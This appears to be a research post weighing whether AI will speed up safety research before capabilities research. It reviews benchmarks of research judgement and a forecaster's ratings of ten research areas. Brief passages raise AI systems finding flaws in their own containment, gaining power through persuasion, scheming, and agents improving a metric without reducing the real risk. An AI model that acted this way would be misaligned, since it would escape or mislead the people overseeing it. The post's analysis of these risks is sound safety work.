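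The commenter's comparison with teaching a model Ainu answers the charge of inconsistency, but Ainu is a favourable example because a model's poor Ainu doesn't hold up AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed largely through poor judgement, so the comparison helps less the more closely a trained skill resembles research judgement.

The commenter's worry about neglected but dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to contain an AI, applies here too. A model trained to do excellent research on containment would presumably get good at finding such flaws. Dai's strategic competence raises the same worry, since an AI could use it to persuade people or to gain power. The safety-to-capabilities ratio would not reflect this danger if "capabilities" covered only coding, maths and the other skills that companies already work hard to improve.

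The post's writer would reconsider if someone showed that a language model could improve at a narrow skill without a more general mechanism that others could reuse. The before-and-after test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could partly answer this. Researchers would train one copy of a model on moral philosophy and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then compare the two on philosophy and on AI research tasks. If the copy trained on philosophy did much better on philosophy but no better on AI research, that would show that the training itself had stayed narrow, but it wouldn't rule out adapting the method to another subject.

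### Automated researchers and their judgement

AI systems already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Part of the four-step argument still holds, because agents that can lower a measured rate of deception can probably also raise a measured score in coding, and capabilities research offers many more such measures to improve.

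Much safety research has no such number, and someone has to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They often expected different results from an experiment, or disagreed about how to weigh a project's importance against its difficulty and novelty. Sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. When a researcher made a judgement after discussion and with strong confidence, others agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals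 that one such researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models, which scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. If all nineteen models had guessed independently, the best would have scored close to 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead is weak evidence of skill on its own. Its improvement with extra reasoning is somewhat better evidence. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time.

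Sarah Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that in November two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. If the ability to judge safety research improved steadily with general capability, these models should have done better than the August ones. A model as good as the experts would almost never score near 50% on 92 pairs, so newer models have not reached expert level just by becoming more capable. The rerun is much weaker evidence that they have got worse, because luck could easily explain a ten-point difference between two models.

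The benchmark has quirks that might hide some improvement. Each proposal answered a question, and both the human experts and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well it did so, but the models often dwelt on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. Models that try harder to answer the question in front of them might therefore do worse on this test. A commenter under *TASTE* complained that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before their discussions.

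A broader measure gives a different picture. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle:

| Test | What the model does | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments about philosophy and AI risk, for comparison with expert ratings | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Gives opinions that the researchers check for logical consistency | 20% |
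| DTBench | Answers questions about decision theory | 20% |

In a consistency check, for example, a model should never rate "A and B" as more likely than "A". Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 as companies released more capable models. By August the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores don't match general capability exactly. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks, but Opus 5 beat it on this one, and Meta's and Google's best general models also scored lower than other models from the same companies.

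Judging an argument and judging a research proposal may be different skills. A reader can find most of an argument's flaws on the page, but has to guess whether a proposed experiment will work. If so, training models in conceptual reasoning makes a modest difference, because they are getting better at it anyway. Cooper and colleagues would reply that timing is what matters, since they want AI to be able to reduce risks before it gains the most dangerous capabilities. There is more room to improve research judgement deliberately, since general progress doesn't seem to be improving it.

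Capabilities researchers would also like AI to have better research judgement. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) calls good judgement "a compute efficiency multiplier", because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same computing power. If a model raised the share of useful experiments from 20% to 40%, a company would get twice as many useful results for the same money. *TastyBench* tested models' judgement of general AI research by asking which of two papers would gather citations faster. Models close to the best at the time did badly, though *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

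The disagreements among the human experts suggest a way to divide this skill, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness. One part is predicting whether an experiment will work, which is useful in any AI research, and the other is knowing which dangers matter most, which is useful mainly for safety. A dataset covering only the knowledge of dangers would be safer to build, but it would not teach a model to tell a workable project from a hopeless one.

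### Which research AI will speed up first

If AI will speed up safety research before other research anyway, there is less reason to take risks to make that happen. One forecaster estimated the order in which AI would make ten areas of research progress ten times as fast as they do with current tools. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, partly by reading papers and partly by asking AI models for ratings, then took a weighted average. Higher numbers mean that AI should speed the area up more easily.

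The averages were 5.21 for the five safety areas and 6.45 for the five capabilities areas. The forecaster therefore expects most capabilities research to reach a tenfold speedup before safety research does. The ratings and weights show where the gap of 1.24 points comes from:

| What makes an area easier to speed up | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
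| Clear feedback on results | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| More need for labour than for computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Commercial interest | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Little harm from a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers can tell more easily whether an idea worked, but they often have to wait for computing power, which extra AI labour doesn't provide. Slightly more than doubling the weight on computing power would eliminate the gap between the averages. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and says they are unsure of the weights. Doubts about scheming affect the conclusion less, since leaving that factor out only reduces the gap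 to about 0.94.

Scores also vary widely within each group. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and methods for controlling untrusted AI (5.78) score higher than improvements to how models are initially trained (5.37), which need enormous amounts of computing power. AI may therefore speed up some safety work quite early, with the conceptual work that Greenblatt and Stastny most want to hand over coming last.

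One commenter expects capabilities researchers to lose some of their advantage over safety researchers in getting faster feedback. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, testing a better model will require longer tasks, so capabilities researchers will wait longer to learn whether a change helped. Many safety questions will still have tests that take minutes or hours. But capabilities researchers can look for quicker substitutes, and how well a model predicts text is already a good one for its initial training.

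The forecaster recommends speeding up progress in helpful skills such as philosophy and forecasting, but is most enthusiastic about people building tools that automate safety research. Turning vague safety problems into measurable ones would also help, because safety research lags furthest behind in feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded on measurable problems. However, agents may improve the measurement without reducing the risk, and models with poor research judgement are unlikely to detect the difference.

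Companies could also favour safety research without finding a skill that helps only safety research. The forecaster suggests that a company use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and promise safety researchers a fixed share of the company's computing power. If the model did safety research ten times as fast as people do, it would do ten months of their work in that month, even if it then proved just as good at capabilities research.
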